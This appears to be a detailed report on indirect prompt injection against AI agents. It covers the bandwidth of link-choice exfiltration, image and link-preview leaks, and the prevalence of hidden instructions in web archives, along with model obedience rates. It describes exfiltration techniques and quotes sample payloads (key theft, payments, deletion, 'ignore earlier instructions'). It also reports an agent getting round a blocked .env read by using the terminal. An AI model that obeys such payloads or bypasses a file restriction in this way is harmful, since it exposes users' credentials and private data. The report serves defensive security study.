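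These reports concern the consumer assistant. The developers' version allowed links from fetched pages, according to Anthropic documentation that lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the newest model. In the same documentation, Anthropic warned of a "residual risk" of data theft despite the address rule. The reports do not show whether Anthropic later changed that version too.

### How much a choice of links can carry

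A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n equally likely links carries log2(n) bits, and a series of choices can distinguish among N possible values after this many requests:

```
bits per request = log2(n)
requests needed  = log2(N) / log2(n), rounded up
```

Suppose each page has 27 links, one for each letter and one to mark the end of the word. Each request can carry log2(27), or about 4.75 bits. Spelling an eight-letter name takes nine requests, which can carry about 43 bits. A real name contains less information because some letter combinations are much more common than others, but the server still receives every letter.

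The end mark shows that the agent finished the word rather than giving up. Paul used his 27th link for the hyphen instead, but his demonstration also had a submit page for the agent to visit after the last letter. Each address repeated the letters already chosen, so even an interrupted attempt would have revealed those letters. His first name was in the log after five requests.

Spelling out private data through requests is slow. If the page's author can list the likely answers in advance, putting more links on the page reduces the number of requests needed. The table shows how many requests it takes to identify one value out of a million.

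| Links on each page | Bits per request | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 6 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 2 |

A page with 1,000 links is practical because, at 40 characters per link, it would be about 40 kB, or roughly 10,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimate. A page with a separate link for each of 1,000 common surnames could collect one surname with a single request, provided that the agent chose the right link.

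A limit on the number of requests therefore reduces the leak without preventing it. Five requests can carry at most about 24 bits if each page has 27 links, and at most about 50 bits if each page has 1,000 links. Anthropic's developer tool lets an operator set such a limit, although its documentation lists no default.

A composed address can carry much more data than a choice among links. The same tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If the domain and fixed parts use 30 of them, 220 remain for data. An address can contain 66 different characters without special encoding, so each one can carry about six bits. If the tool let Claude compose the address, a single request could carry around 1,330 bits, as much as 280 choices among 27 links. Anthropic's rule against composed addresses therefore made large leaks harder, although small ones remained possible through the exception for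 links.

Small leaks can still be serious. A name and a home town may help an attacker answer a security question, and a password short enough to fit in an address can give them access to an entire account.

### Images in a reply

A model can also cause a request without calling any tool. Many chat products display replies written in Markdown, which lets a model include an image by writing the image's address. The user's browser requests that address automatically when it displays the reply. If the model has put private data in the address, the browser sends that data to the server hosting the image.

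The security company PromptArmor found this weakness in Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026) describes a test in which the user asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail. One message contained an injection in white text on a white background. The user did not have to open that message, because the assistant read it while searching the inbox.

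The attacker presented the injected request as a feedback form about the search results. The request was for the assistant to put the emails' contents into a link to the attacker's Google Form and display the link as an image. Google Forms accepts answers contained in a link, so the browser submitted the form when it tried to load the image. The attacker could then read the emails in the form's responses.

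Superhuman's content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load material, would have blocked an image from an unknown server. But it allowed docs.google.com, where Google hosts its forms. PromptArmor extracted the full text of several emails with one reply and parts of more than 40 emails with another. The emails included financial, legal and medical information.

The injection did not need to be hidden, since PromptArmor notes that plain text in an unopened email would also have worked. In a test of Superhuman Go, a related assistant that reads the page open in the browser, the attack came from a web page instead. The user asked for help with negative comments on a review site, and an injection on the site made the assistant add a one-pixel image to its reply. The image's address contained revenue and cost figures from an email in the user's connected Gmail account.

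Removing docs.google.com from the policy to close the Google Forms loophole would have left two other faults. The one-pixel image came directly from the attacker's domain, and Superhuman Mail's web search could open any address, including one that the assistant had composed from the user's emails.

PromptArmor reported the first problems on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and deployed its first patch a day later. PromptArmor reported further findings in January, and Superhuman deployed more patches on 11 January, the day before the two companies made the case public.

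Other products have had similar faults. In a September 2025 case, also in Willison's collection, Salesforce's policy still listed a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received data about sales leads on their own server. Salesforce corrected the policy and added a control on the links its agent could generate. PromptArmor's *Codex for everything exfiltrates connected data* describes the same combination of an image and a Google Form in OpenAI's Codex, where the review process did not show the user the hostile email.

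Asking the user for approval does not help if the request goes out first. In a test of Notion AI, which edits documents, PromptArmor placed the image in a proposed edit. The browser loaded the image to display the proposal, so the attacker received salary expectations and notes on job candidates whether or not the user accepted the edit.

The image may also load later, in another program. In May 2026, Willison discussed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. If an injection had shaped the message, images in it could send data to an attacker when the user opened it. That data could include short links that let anyone who received them download the user's complete OneDrive files without logging in.

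### Link previews in chat services

The request that Slack or Discord makes to preview a posted link can also leak data. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) discusses a warning about this from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. If a chatbot has access to private data, an injection could make it post an address that contains some of that data. The chat service would then request the address, even if nobody clicked on it.

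The chatbot doesn't need a fetch tool for this, only permission to post a message. Restricting which pages the model may open would not prevent the leak, because the chat service makes the request. Rehberger pointed out that an application can turn off previews for the links and media it posts to Slack. That stops the automatic request, but a person who clicks the link will still send the data.

The warning dates from August 2024, and chat services may have changed how they handle previews since then. As with images, the risk depends on what other software does with the model's text.

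### The Antigravity demonstration

Coding agents often have more than one way to send a request, and they work where source code and passwords are stored. In November 2025, PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's code editor, in which Gemini works as an agent. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* begins with a developer doing an ordinary task, connecting an application to an Oracle business system. The developer gives the agent the address of an integration guide found online.

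PromptArmor hid an injection in one-point text halfway through the guide. The injection described a fictitious tool that would help the developer understand the code. To use the tool, the agent had to collect code samples and the developer's credentials for Amazon's cloud service, write them into an address and open it in a browser. The pretext suited the task, since a developer learning a new integration might well want such a tool.

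The credentials were in a file named .env, where programmers commonly keep passwords and keys. Antigravity's default settings blocked the agent's file-reading tool from opening this file, because the developer had listed it among the files to leave out of the project's shared code. After being blocked, the agent printed the file with a terminal command. According to Willison, the agent's displayed reasoning shows that it recognised the restriction and looked for another way to read the file.

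The agent then ran a short Python script to encode the credentials and code so they would fit in an address. It passed the address to a browser subagent, an agent that operates a web browser. Antigravity restricts this browser to a list of approved domains, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive. The subagent opened the address, and the credentials and code appeared in PromptArmor's log.

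The file restriction applied to one tool but not to the terminal, and the domain list included a site built for recording requests. PromptArmor had accepted Antigravity's recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask a person to review its plans and commands. A developer watching the session could have stopped it, but Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background.

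The attack required the browser tools to be switched on, but PromptArmor reports finding three other ways to extract data without them. PromptArmor wrote the hostile guide, chose the task, and sells a service that monitors the risks of AI products. The demonstration is good evidence that the steps worked together in the version the company tested, but it does not show how often the agent would have followed the guide's instructions.

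Google already warned new users of Antigravity about data exfiltration. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google knew of the risk, so it published its findings without reporting them privately first. Google's page for security researchers listed data exfiltration through the browser agent as a known issue that the company was working to fix, so reports of it did not qualify for a reward. Another researcher had reported that Antigravity could leak data through Markdown images, and said that Google classified this as intended behaviour. Neither PromptArmor nor Willison mentions a completed fix for the browser route, so it is unclear whether later versions of Antigravity still allow it.

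## Instructions to agents in genuine documentation

Honest publishers also write instructions for agents into their documentation, often where human visitors won't see them. They point agents to a shorter version of a page, explain how to search the site or ask for reports of mistakes. This text reaches an agent the same way the false integration guide did in PromptArmor's Antigravity test, so an agent can't tell from the method of delivery whether an instruction is safe to follow.

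### Writing for agents and llms.txt

Publishers have practical reasons to treat agents as a separate audience. Osmani (2026), a director at Google Cloud AI, warns in *Agentic Engine Optimization (AEO)* that an agent may cut a long page short, skip it or make up an answer. His example is a Cisco quick start guide of about 193,000 tokens, enough to fill the entire input of many agents.

One common remedy is llms.txt, which lists a site's pages for language models. Jeremy Howard proposed it in September 2024. The file uses Markdown and usually gives the site's name, a one-line description and a list of links with a short explanation of each, as in this invented example:

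```
# Example Payments
> An API for taking card payments.

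## Guides
- [Quick start](/docs/quickstart.md): Take a test payment
- [Authentication](/docs/auth.md): Create and replace API keys
```

An agent with a question about keys can read the list and fetch only the second page. Some sites also publish llms-full.txt, which contains the full documentation in one file.

If a site lists all its pages in one file, the file may be too long to fit in an agent's input. The agent then has to search it for keywords, and each failed search uses more time and tokens. Cloudflare has more than 5,000 pages of documentation, so it publishes a separate llms.txt for each main section and a short file at the root that links to them. It also leaves out about 450 pages that contain little except links to other pages.

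Google Search does not officially recommend llms.txt, as Osmani acknowledges, and few agents seem to look for the file unprompted, judging by the low request counts that Pizzol cited. Publishers therefore mention it in the pages that agents do fetch. Mintlify puts a notice in every Markdown page with the address of llms.txt and an instruction to use the file before exploring further. Langlois, writing for Mintlify, explains that the company moved the notice from the bottom of the page to the top because coding agents often truncate or summarise long pages.

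### Cloudflare's hidden directive

Cloudflare goes further and hides a directive for language models in every HTML page of its developer documentation. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* (Jesus and Morrison, April 2026) includes the full text. The directive begins with "STOP!" and tells agents to request the Markdown version because HTML "wastes context". It explains that they can do this by adding index.md to the page's address or by sending an Accept header, and it gives the addresses of llms.txt and llms-full.txt.

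HTML contains menus and layout code that an agent rarely needs. Cloudflare measured up to 80% fewer tokens per page when it served Markdown instead. But in February 2026, only three of seven agents tested (Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor) asked for Markdown by default, so the directive is for the agents that don't. Cloudflare removes it from the Markdown version so that an agent that has already followed it doesn't keep looking for another Markdown version.

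Jesus and Morrison also report that an agent answering technical questions used 31% fewer tokens and finished 66% faster on Cloudflare's documentation than on average across other large sites. The agent ran Kimi-k2.5 in OpenCode and started from each site's llms.txt file.

These figures do not measure the effect of the directive. The test agent probably never saw it, because the links in Cloudflare's llms.txt lead to Markdown pages and OpenCode requests Markdown anyway. The savings more likely come from how Cloudflare organises its lists and pages. Jesus and Morrison do not give the number of questions or sites, or say how many agents followed the directive. Cloudflare chose the comparison and was promoting a tool that scores websites on how well they serve agents.

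### The Mintlify feedback block

On 13 April 2026, Sarah Wooders tried to give her agent the specification for Agent Skills, the format of Skill files. Mintlify hosts the specification's website, which has a button for copying a page as Markdown. According to *Protocol vs. Prompt Injection* (2026), a blog post by the team at rtrvr.ai, Wooders found that the copied text included a line crediting Mintlify and a block of instructions for agents, neither of which appeared on the page.

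In the block, Mintlify asked agents to report incorrect, outdated or confusing documentation by sending a POST request with two fields, the path of the page and a description of the problem. Agents were supposed to do this only when they had something specific to report. The address for the requests was on the documentation site's own domain, in a section that handled feedback for Mintlify.

Mintlify's documentation confirms much of this account. On 14 April, it still described the feature as enabled by default for all documentation sites. The reports appeared in the site owner's dashboard with a badge that distinguished them from human feedback. The rtrvr.ai team emphasises that the requests went to Mintlify's endpoint, but the site owner could read the reports and was best placed to correct the page.

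The block also began with an instruction to include it in any summary of the page. Wooders dismissed the credit line as "context pollution" but called the feedback instructions "literally self-replicating injected prompts". If one agent summarised the page for another, the second could receive the instructions without visiting the site.

Attackers use the same mechanism. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) discusses Håkon Måløy's discovery that Microsoft's Copilot could copy hidden instructions from a source document into a new one. The new document could then affect whoever used it with Copilot next. Mintlify's block could spread similarly, although it contained only a request for feedback.

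Mintlify may have had a more ordinary reason for asking that the block appear in summaries, which was to make sure the main model received it. If a small model like the one in Claude Code's fetch tool left the block out, the main model could not act on it. But the same request would also put the block in summaries for people and other agents, so Wooders's objection still applies.

According to the rtrvr.ai team, Nick Khami, Mintlify's chief technology officer, replied that the company was reverting the change and would "likely put up an RFC before attempting this again". An RFC, or request for comments, is a public proposal that invites criticism. On 17 April, four days after Wooders's post, Mintlify's *Product updates* (2026) announced agent feedback as a beta feature, without mentioning an RFC. When site owners turned it on, Mintlify again added feedback instructions to the Markdown pages.

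Mintlify later changed the method as well. By 25 August, according to Mintlify's *Collect page feedback from users and AI agents*, agents submitted reports through submit_feedback, a tool on a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An agent can use the tool only if it is connected to that server, and an ordinary fetch tool does not make that connection. In November, Mintlify also rejected reports about pages that did not exist on the site.

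Fern, another documentation host, also asks agents for feedback by default. Its *Document agent feedback feature for AI agents* describes a directive that appears at the top of every page served to agents, but not in the version for people. The directive asks agents to send Fern's server the page's address, a message, the agent's name and whether the experience was positive or negative. Site owners can replace it. A cooperative agent would send a report even when the documentation had worked, whereas Mintlify asked agents to write only about problems.

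### The "For agents" experiment

The opening of Cloudflare's directive and headings such as "For agents" are based on the assumption that a model pays special attention to text addressed to it. The experiments in passo.uno's *Does whispering to agents in docs help?* give little support to this idea. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose between two procedures for reaching an invented place called Bellwater. It chose the experimenter's preferred procedure in 5 of 15 runs without a recommendation, and in all 15 when the text explicitly recommended it.

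The experimenter then varied the format of the recommendation, for example by giving it a heading, placing it inside other prose or labelling it for AI agents. Sonnet followed it every time, with or without the label, so the test could not show whether the label helped.

A second experiment left more room for a difference. Sonnet answered questions using one of three versions of some documentation:

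| Version | Correct decisions | Fully correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary documentation | 100% | 100% |
| With a conflicting block under a generic heading | 34.5% | 20% |
| With the same block headed "For agents" | 34.5% | 20% |

The conflicting block made the results much worse, but the label made no measurable difference. The experimenter does not say how many runs this test included, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. In a third experiment, which used a quick start guide from the database company Pinecone, Sonnet answered correctly in 12 of 12 runs whether the guide had no special section, a section headed as a recommendation, or the same section headed for AI agents.

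The conflicting block made Sonnet get almost two-thirds of its decisions wrong under either heading, so Sonnet was not ignoring instructions in documentation. Addressing the text to agents made Sonnet neither more nor less likely to follow it. The experimenter suggests that models have reason not to favour such text because it resembles prompt injection, but if Sonnet had treated it as an attack, it should have made fewer mistakes with the version addressed to agents.

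The experiments are weaker evidence about whether agents obey instructions. Sonnet had to work out the correct procedure from contradictory documentation, so it could choose wrongly while trying to answer the question. It did not have to do anything outside the task, such as send a report to a stranger. Ye and colleagues came closer to testing that by hiding a fake user request in a page, and most models almost never complied. The passo.uno results also come from one model family, so they can't be used to predict how many agents would have followed Mintlify's request.

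For an honest publisher, clear, current instructions therefore matter more than addressing the agent. Misleading pages don't need to address agents either, which is a security concern. Fake documentation, such as the pages the security company Zscaler found for a software library, can look like an ordinary guide throughout.

### Where guidance ends and injection begins

In the broad sense, all of these texts are indirect prompt injection. Firecrawl's account of Google's categories of embedded prompts lists "helpful instructions" alongside pranks and attempts to influence search results. Automated security checks can be just as broad. In March 2026, Snyk (2026) rated a Mintlify Skill a medium risk partly because it told agents to read llms.txt and public documentation. That warning is technically reasonable, but it would apply to almost any agent that looks things up.

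The rtrvr.ai team proposes a narrower test based on whether the agent knows what it is doing and whether the site owner agreed. This test leaves out the user, although the agent works for the user and may hold their private information. Four other questions distinguish the Cloudflare and Mintlify cases more clearly.

| Question | Cloudflare's directive | Mintlify's block in April | Mintlify's later tool |
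|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person see the text on the page? | No | No, but it appears in copied Markdown | The tool is separate from the page |
| Does it serve the user's task? | Yes | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| Does the agent send data it has written? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the user agree? | Not explicitly | No | Partly, if the user connected the agent to the server |

Both publishers left their instructions off the displayed page, so visibility does not distinguish the two cases. Developers also hide text for good reasons, such as describing a page to blind visitors. The passo.uno article calls visible instructions for agents "deeply awkward" for human readers, which gives publishers a reason to hide them. But hidden text causes suspicion even when it does little. A complaint forced Monperrus to stop his logging experiment.

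How easily a person can check the hidden text also matters. Wooders could read Mintlify's block because the copy button gave her the text intended for her agent. Cloudflare has a similar button, but the Markdown omits the company's directive, so a visitor would have to open the HTML source or read Cloudflare's blog to find it. Prisma, which makes database software, sets a stricter standard for its own documentation and wants the Markdown version of a page to match the HTML. Mintlify's *Almost half your docs traffic is AI* makes a similar promise about serving separate versions, saying that "nothing is hidden or duplicated". The feedback block did not fit that description, and neither does a component that Mintlify released on 17 April, which lets authors write text that appears only in the Markdown version.

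Cloudflare's instruction has a stronger case than Mintlify's as far as the user's task is concerned. A developer who wants an answer benefits if the agent reads the same page with fewer tokens. Reporting an error to Mintlify might help later readers, and perhaps the same developer on another day, but it doesn't help the agent answer the current question. However, an agent can't rely on a page's own claims about usefulness, because PromptArmor's false guide also offered a tool that would supposedly help the developer.

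The two publishers differ most in what they ask agents to send. An agent that follows Cloudflare's directive requests the same page again at a new address. That address contains nothing about the user, and Cloudflare learns little except that some software requested the Markdown. An agent that followed Mintlify's block would write its own message. The fields were narrow, and neither Wooders nor the rtrvr.ai team reports that anyone's private data leaked. But an agent explaining why an instruction failed might quote an error message, name a file or describe what its user was building.

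Langfuse (2025), which makes software for developers of language-model applications, is a harder case. Its Markdown pages end with instructions for agents to search the documentation instead of guessing when a page lacks the answer. This serves the user's task well, but Langfuse also asks for specific, self-contained questions, which can reveal what the developer is working on. Developers reveal the same thing when they type into a search box, but there they choose the words themselves.

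Consent is therefore most important when an agent sends text based on the user's session. Mintlify's change of 17 April gave the choice to site owners, who can decide for their website but not for every visitor's agent. The later MCP tool moved the choice closer to the user, because someone has to connect the agent to the server and the agent's software can display a call to submit_feedback as a separate action. Connecting the agent is still not full consent to every report, since a developer may have done so only to search the documentation.

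The rtrvr.ai team would go further and keep all instructions out of page content, in a separate channel of the kind it sells. It compares Mintlify's block to the 2024 polyfill.io incident, in which a company took over a widely used script-delivery service and began sending visitors to malicious sites. In both cases, a supplier could change what visitors to many sites received without each owner's approval. But Mintlify had documented its feature, limited the reports to specific problems and shown them to site owners, so calling the two cases "identical in mechanism" overstates their similarity.

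Publishers can't keep all instructions out of documentation. Separate channels for reaching agents were rare in April, when Cloudflare scanned websites drawn from the 200,000 most visited domains. It found two new standards, one for describing MCP servers and one for listing APIs, on fewer than 15 sites in total. Only 3.9% of sites served Markdown on request. Publishers who wanted to reach agents then had few practical alternatives to writing in the page, although that does not excuse asking agents to repeat the message elsewhere.

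A reasonable rule would let an agent follow a pointer to another version of the same page without asking the user, but require the user's permission before the agent sends a publisher anything it has written. The rule would permit Cloudflare's directive and stop Mintlify's original block from working without the user's knowledge. It would also interrupt useful searches like Langfuse's, unless users could give permission once for each site.

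## How common hidden instructions are, and how often models obey them

The danger from hidden instructions depends on their prevalence (the share of web pages that contain one) and on obedience (how often a model follows one it reads). Researchers estimate prevalence by searching web archives, and obedience by giving models pages that contain such instructions.

### Injections in a web archive

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, or separately named sites. They collected known injection phrases from earlier research and incident reports, swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 variants, and looked for these in every page and its HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before the page.

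The search returned 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked them by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Pages far outnumber hosts because a site may repeat the same text on every page. One template, a request to the model for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

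The researchers then added matches from Censys and Shodan, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They had searched these two services specifically for injections, so the larger set is useful for classifying injections but not for estimating how common they are.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to people. Just over half were in HTTP headers, usually under the made-up name X-AI. A fetch tool that returns only a page's content would drop these, so many of the injections probably never reach an agent's model. Others were in structured data, comments and metadata. When the researchers opened the pages in a browser in January 2026, 2,703 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary HTML elements were hidden and 236 were visible. Most of the rest were no longer on the pages.

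The most common way to hide text in an HTML element was to give it a colour close to the background. The researchers counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 as hidden this way. Accessibility guidelines use that threshold for comfortable reading, so some of this text may be faint but legible. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a much larger share of visible text, with 37.8% of injections in plain view. Unit 42 used data from its own security monitoring instead of a web archive, which may explain much of the difference.

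Most injections did not try to steal anything. The categories in the table overlap because one injection can have several objectives.

| Objective | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Make a bot identify itself | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
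| Replace the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Extract private data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The third group, honeypots, tell an agent to contact an outside address (a callback) or do something else that would reveal its presence. Khodayari and colleagues put 598 injections, or 3.9% of the total, in this group. These came from only 41 pages on 18 hosts. One injection tells the agent to request a page, filling in the name of its model and the sum of two numbers.

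Requests for the system prompt were much rarer, with nine injections on six pages. One payload in the data-extraction group is an instruction for the model to email a limerick about cheese and a copy of its prompt.

About 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample came from site operators, another 18% were in material such as job listings, and the rest were in comments and other user posts. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the affected pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

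### What a phrase search misses

A search for known phrases finds only the hidden instructions that contain them. Neither Mintlify's feedback block nor PromptArmor's false integration guide needed to tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, so a search for such commands could easily miss both. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task directly, but this figure partly reflects the phrases they searched for.

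Their search could also miss instructions that were in other languages, encoded or inside images. Common Crawl does not capture pages behind a login, and a site that uses cloaking can send the crawler a clean page. The researchers therefore present their count as a lower bound.

Phrase searches also produce false alarms, because security writers quote the commands that attackers use. Unit 42's report even begins with an instruction for AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in it. This instruction is real, but it is meant to protect the agents.

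### Google's 32% increase

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, which contain two to three billion pages each. Google searched for common injection phrases and used its Gemini model to judge whether each match fit the page's subject or looked out of place. People then reviewed the results.

Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or requests for AI agents to stay away. One site planted a link, as with a callback, but tried to waste agents' resources by luring them to a second page that would send them endless text. Google found only a few attempts to steal data or delete files and considered them unsophisticated.

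Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it does not give the starting number. An increase from 25 to 33 could be the work of one person who added a payload to eight pages. The same 32% increase from 25,000 to 33,000 would suggest that many more people were trying the technique, or that a few were using it on a very large scale. Google also does not say whether it counted pages or sites, or whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot.

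### Forcepoint's ten payloads

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* examines ten live sites that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four stock phrases. Several of the payloads would do serious harm if an agent with the right tools obeyed them, including a request for an API key, an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and a command to delete what appears to be a backup directory. Others are only meant to make the model recommend the site or refuse to summarise it. Four of the ten payloads are in HTML comments, while the deletion command is in plain view.

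The eighth payload is hidden with a style class normally used for screen-reader text. Sewani suggests that it may be a test that attackers distributed widely to find vulnerable systems before using more harmful payloads. He also takes it as a sign that several attackers share a template or toolkit.

The evidence for this is thin. Sewani does not describe a callback or any other way for the author to learn which systems obeyed. People also copy well-known phrases without working together. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they counted, and that site operators had placed most of those injections on their own pages. The eighth payload could equally be a prank by the site's owner. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which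 covers both companies' reports.

Sewani writes that every case ends with the agent taking a real action, but he does not document an agent obeying any of the ten payloads. His examples overlap with other reports. Unit 42 also lists the site with the $5,000 request, so adding up different companies' findings would count some sites twice.

### How models responded to injections from real pages

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would obey the injections they had found. They chose 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page once in each of four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 of these, or 1.6%.

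Models obeyed most often when they read the page as plain text, in 3.9% of runs, compared with 1.1% for HTML or a snapshot of the page's structure and 0.2% for the full server response. According to the researchers, HTML can show that a sentence is hidden, while conversion to plain text removes the evidence. A fetch tool that converts pages to Markdown may have the same effect.

But the low rates for the longer formats do not always mean that a model resisted. About 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the full-response runs failed, mainly because the page was too long for the model.

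Small models were the easiest to manipulate, obeying in 8% of their plain-text runs. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, obeyed in five of their 800 runs across all formats, or 0.6%. The models had no tools, so the experiment measured how often an injection changed a summary, not how often it would make an agent send a request or run a command.

The researchers found the injections by searching for phrases, which probably lowered these rates. A phrase search finds well-known commands, and Ye and colleagues suspected that models may resist such commands because they are familiar.

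### Zscaler's two deceptive sites

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, tested models on two deceptive sites that the security company had found online. The first imitated the documentation of a Python library called requests-secure-v2 and was full of search keywords, so that an agent looking for the library or for help installing it would probably find the site.

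Hidden text on the page described a missing-licence error and told the agent to fix it by buying a $3 developer key. One copy of the instruction was in a JSON-LD block, and another was in an element positioned far off the left edge of the screen. The page also contained code to take a cryptocurrency payment and then display a fake key.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments without a spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money was at risk. The agent made a payment when running on four of the models: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

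Four of the 26 models (15%) paid, but that share is not the chance that an agent will pay on a given visit. Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model. If it ran each one once, a model that pays on one visit in ten would have had a 90% chance of passing.

The test also does not isolate the effect of the hidden text. The visible page offered the same payment options to people, and Zscaler does not report a comparison with a version that lacked the hidden instructions. The four models may have treated the payment as an ordinary step in setting up a library. The page's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts, so these do not show that the page deceived any agent outside the test.

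The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told models to ignore their earlier instructions and treat the site as the official, verified source. For this test, Zscaler removed the agent's payment tools and asked it to identify trustworthy DeBank sites under three conditions:

| What the agent received | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
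| The fake site and the official DeBank site | None of 26 |
| The fake site and other web sources, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

When a trusted page gave the models a correct address to compare with the fake one, both errors disappeared. The correct address plausibly helped, but each of the other conditions produced only one error among 26 models. Without the number of runs, it is hard to rule out chance.

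### Attack tests on recent models

Real injections are often crude, so developers and security companies also test models against skilled attackers. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

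Later tests include Anthropic's newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5 under repeated attack. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports results from a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and VentureBeat reports the coding test.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
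| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark of 1,130 attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks in coding, without extra safeguards | 7.03% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark of 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 14 times as often in the coding test as in the benchmark. For the coding test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to its target. A model's obedience rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker and the number of attempts.

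Comparisons between companies' models are difficult for the same reason. Gray Swan also used Shade to test a model called Beam, by replaying 85 recorded agent sessions from the point where the injection appeared. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Shade had trained against Claude models. Another company's model might therefore look safer only because Shade had not learned its weaknesses. The report also warns that a model can behave unexpectedly when it continues a session recorded with a different model.

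In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 attempts succeeded when the models operated a browser, though with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 2.6%. But the same models obeyed handwritten instructions in coding agents' Skill files in up to 100% of cases. Saban concludes that developers have trained models to resist attacks mainly in the browser, where attackers most often target them.

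The kind of file may also affect how often agents obey hidden instructions. An agent is supposed to follow a Skill, but it usually reads a web page only for information. Documentation falls between the two, so neither of Saban's results reliably shows how often a coding agent would obey instructions hidden in a stranger's guide.

Anthropic tested its models against adaptive attacks, allowing the attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. Without extra safeguards, the success rates were 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable to adaptive attacks in the browser than in coding, the reverse of what Saban found for the earlier models.

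Opus 5 did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The result is for Anthropic's own software, so the company's safeguards may have contributed along with the model.

### From one attempt to many readings

A low rate per attempt can still lead to frequent successes when many agents read the same page. If each reading has the same probability p of success and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success in n readings is:

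```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.005 and n = 200:
1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63
```

At a success rate of 0.5% per reading, an attacker would average one success in 200 readings and have about a 63% chance of at least one. After 1,000 readings, the chance of at least one success exceeds 99%.

Attack attempts are not fully independent. If they were, a success rate of 4.7% per attempt against Opus 4.5 would lead to at least one success in about 38% of cases after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The measured rates were probably lower because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so further attempts often failed on the same ones.

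The same is true of a single page. Suppose the 0.5% average comes from one payload in 200 that always works, while the other 199 never do. More readings of a page would then not change whether its payload succeeds. The 63% figure applies only if every reading has its own small chance of success, for example because the agents have different tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the agents have already found the page. Agents choose pages from search results and links. If they instead read pages at random, and one page in 124,000 contained an injection that worked 0.5% of the time, they would obey an injection about once in every 25 million readings. The fake documentation Zscaler described was a greater threat than that average suggests because its author designed it to appear in searches for a particular library.

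### Models that notice the injection

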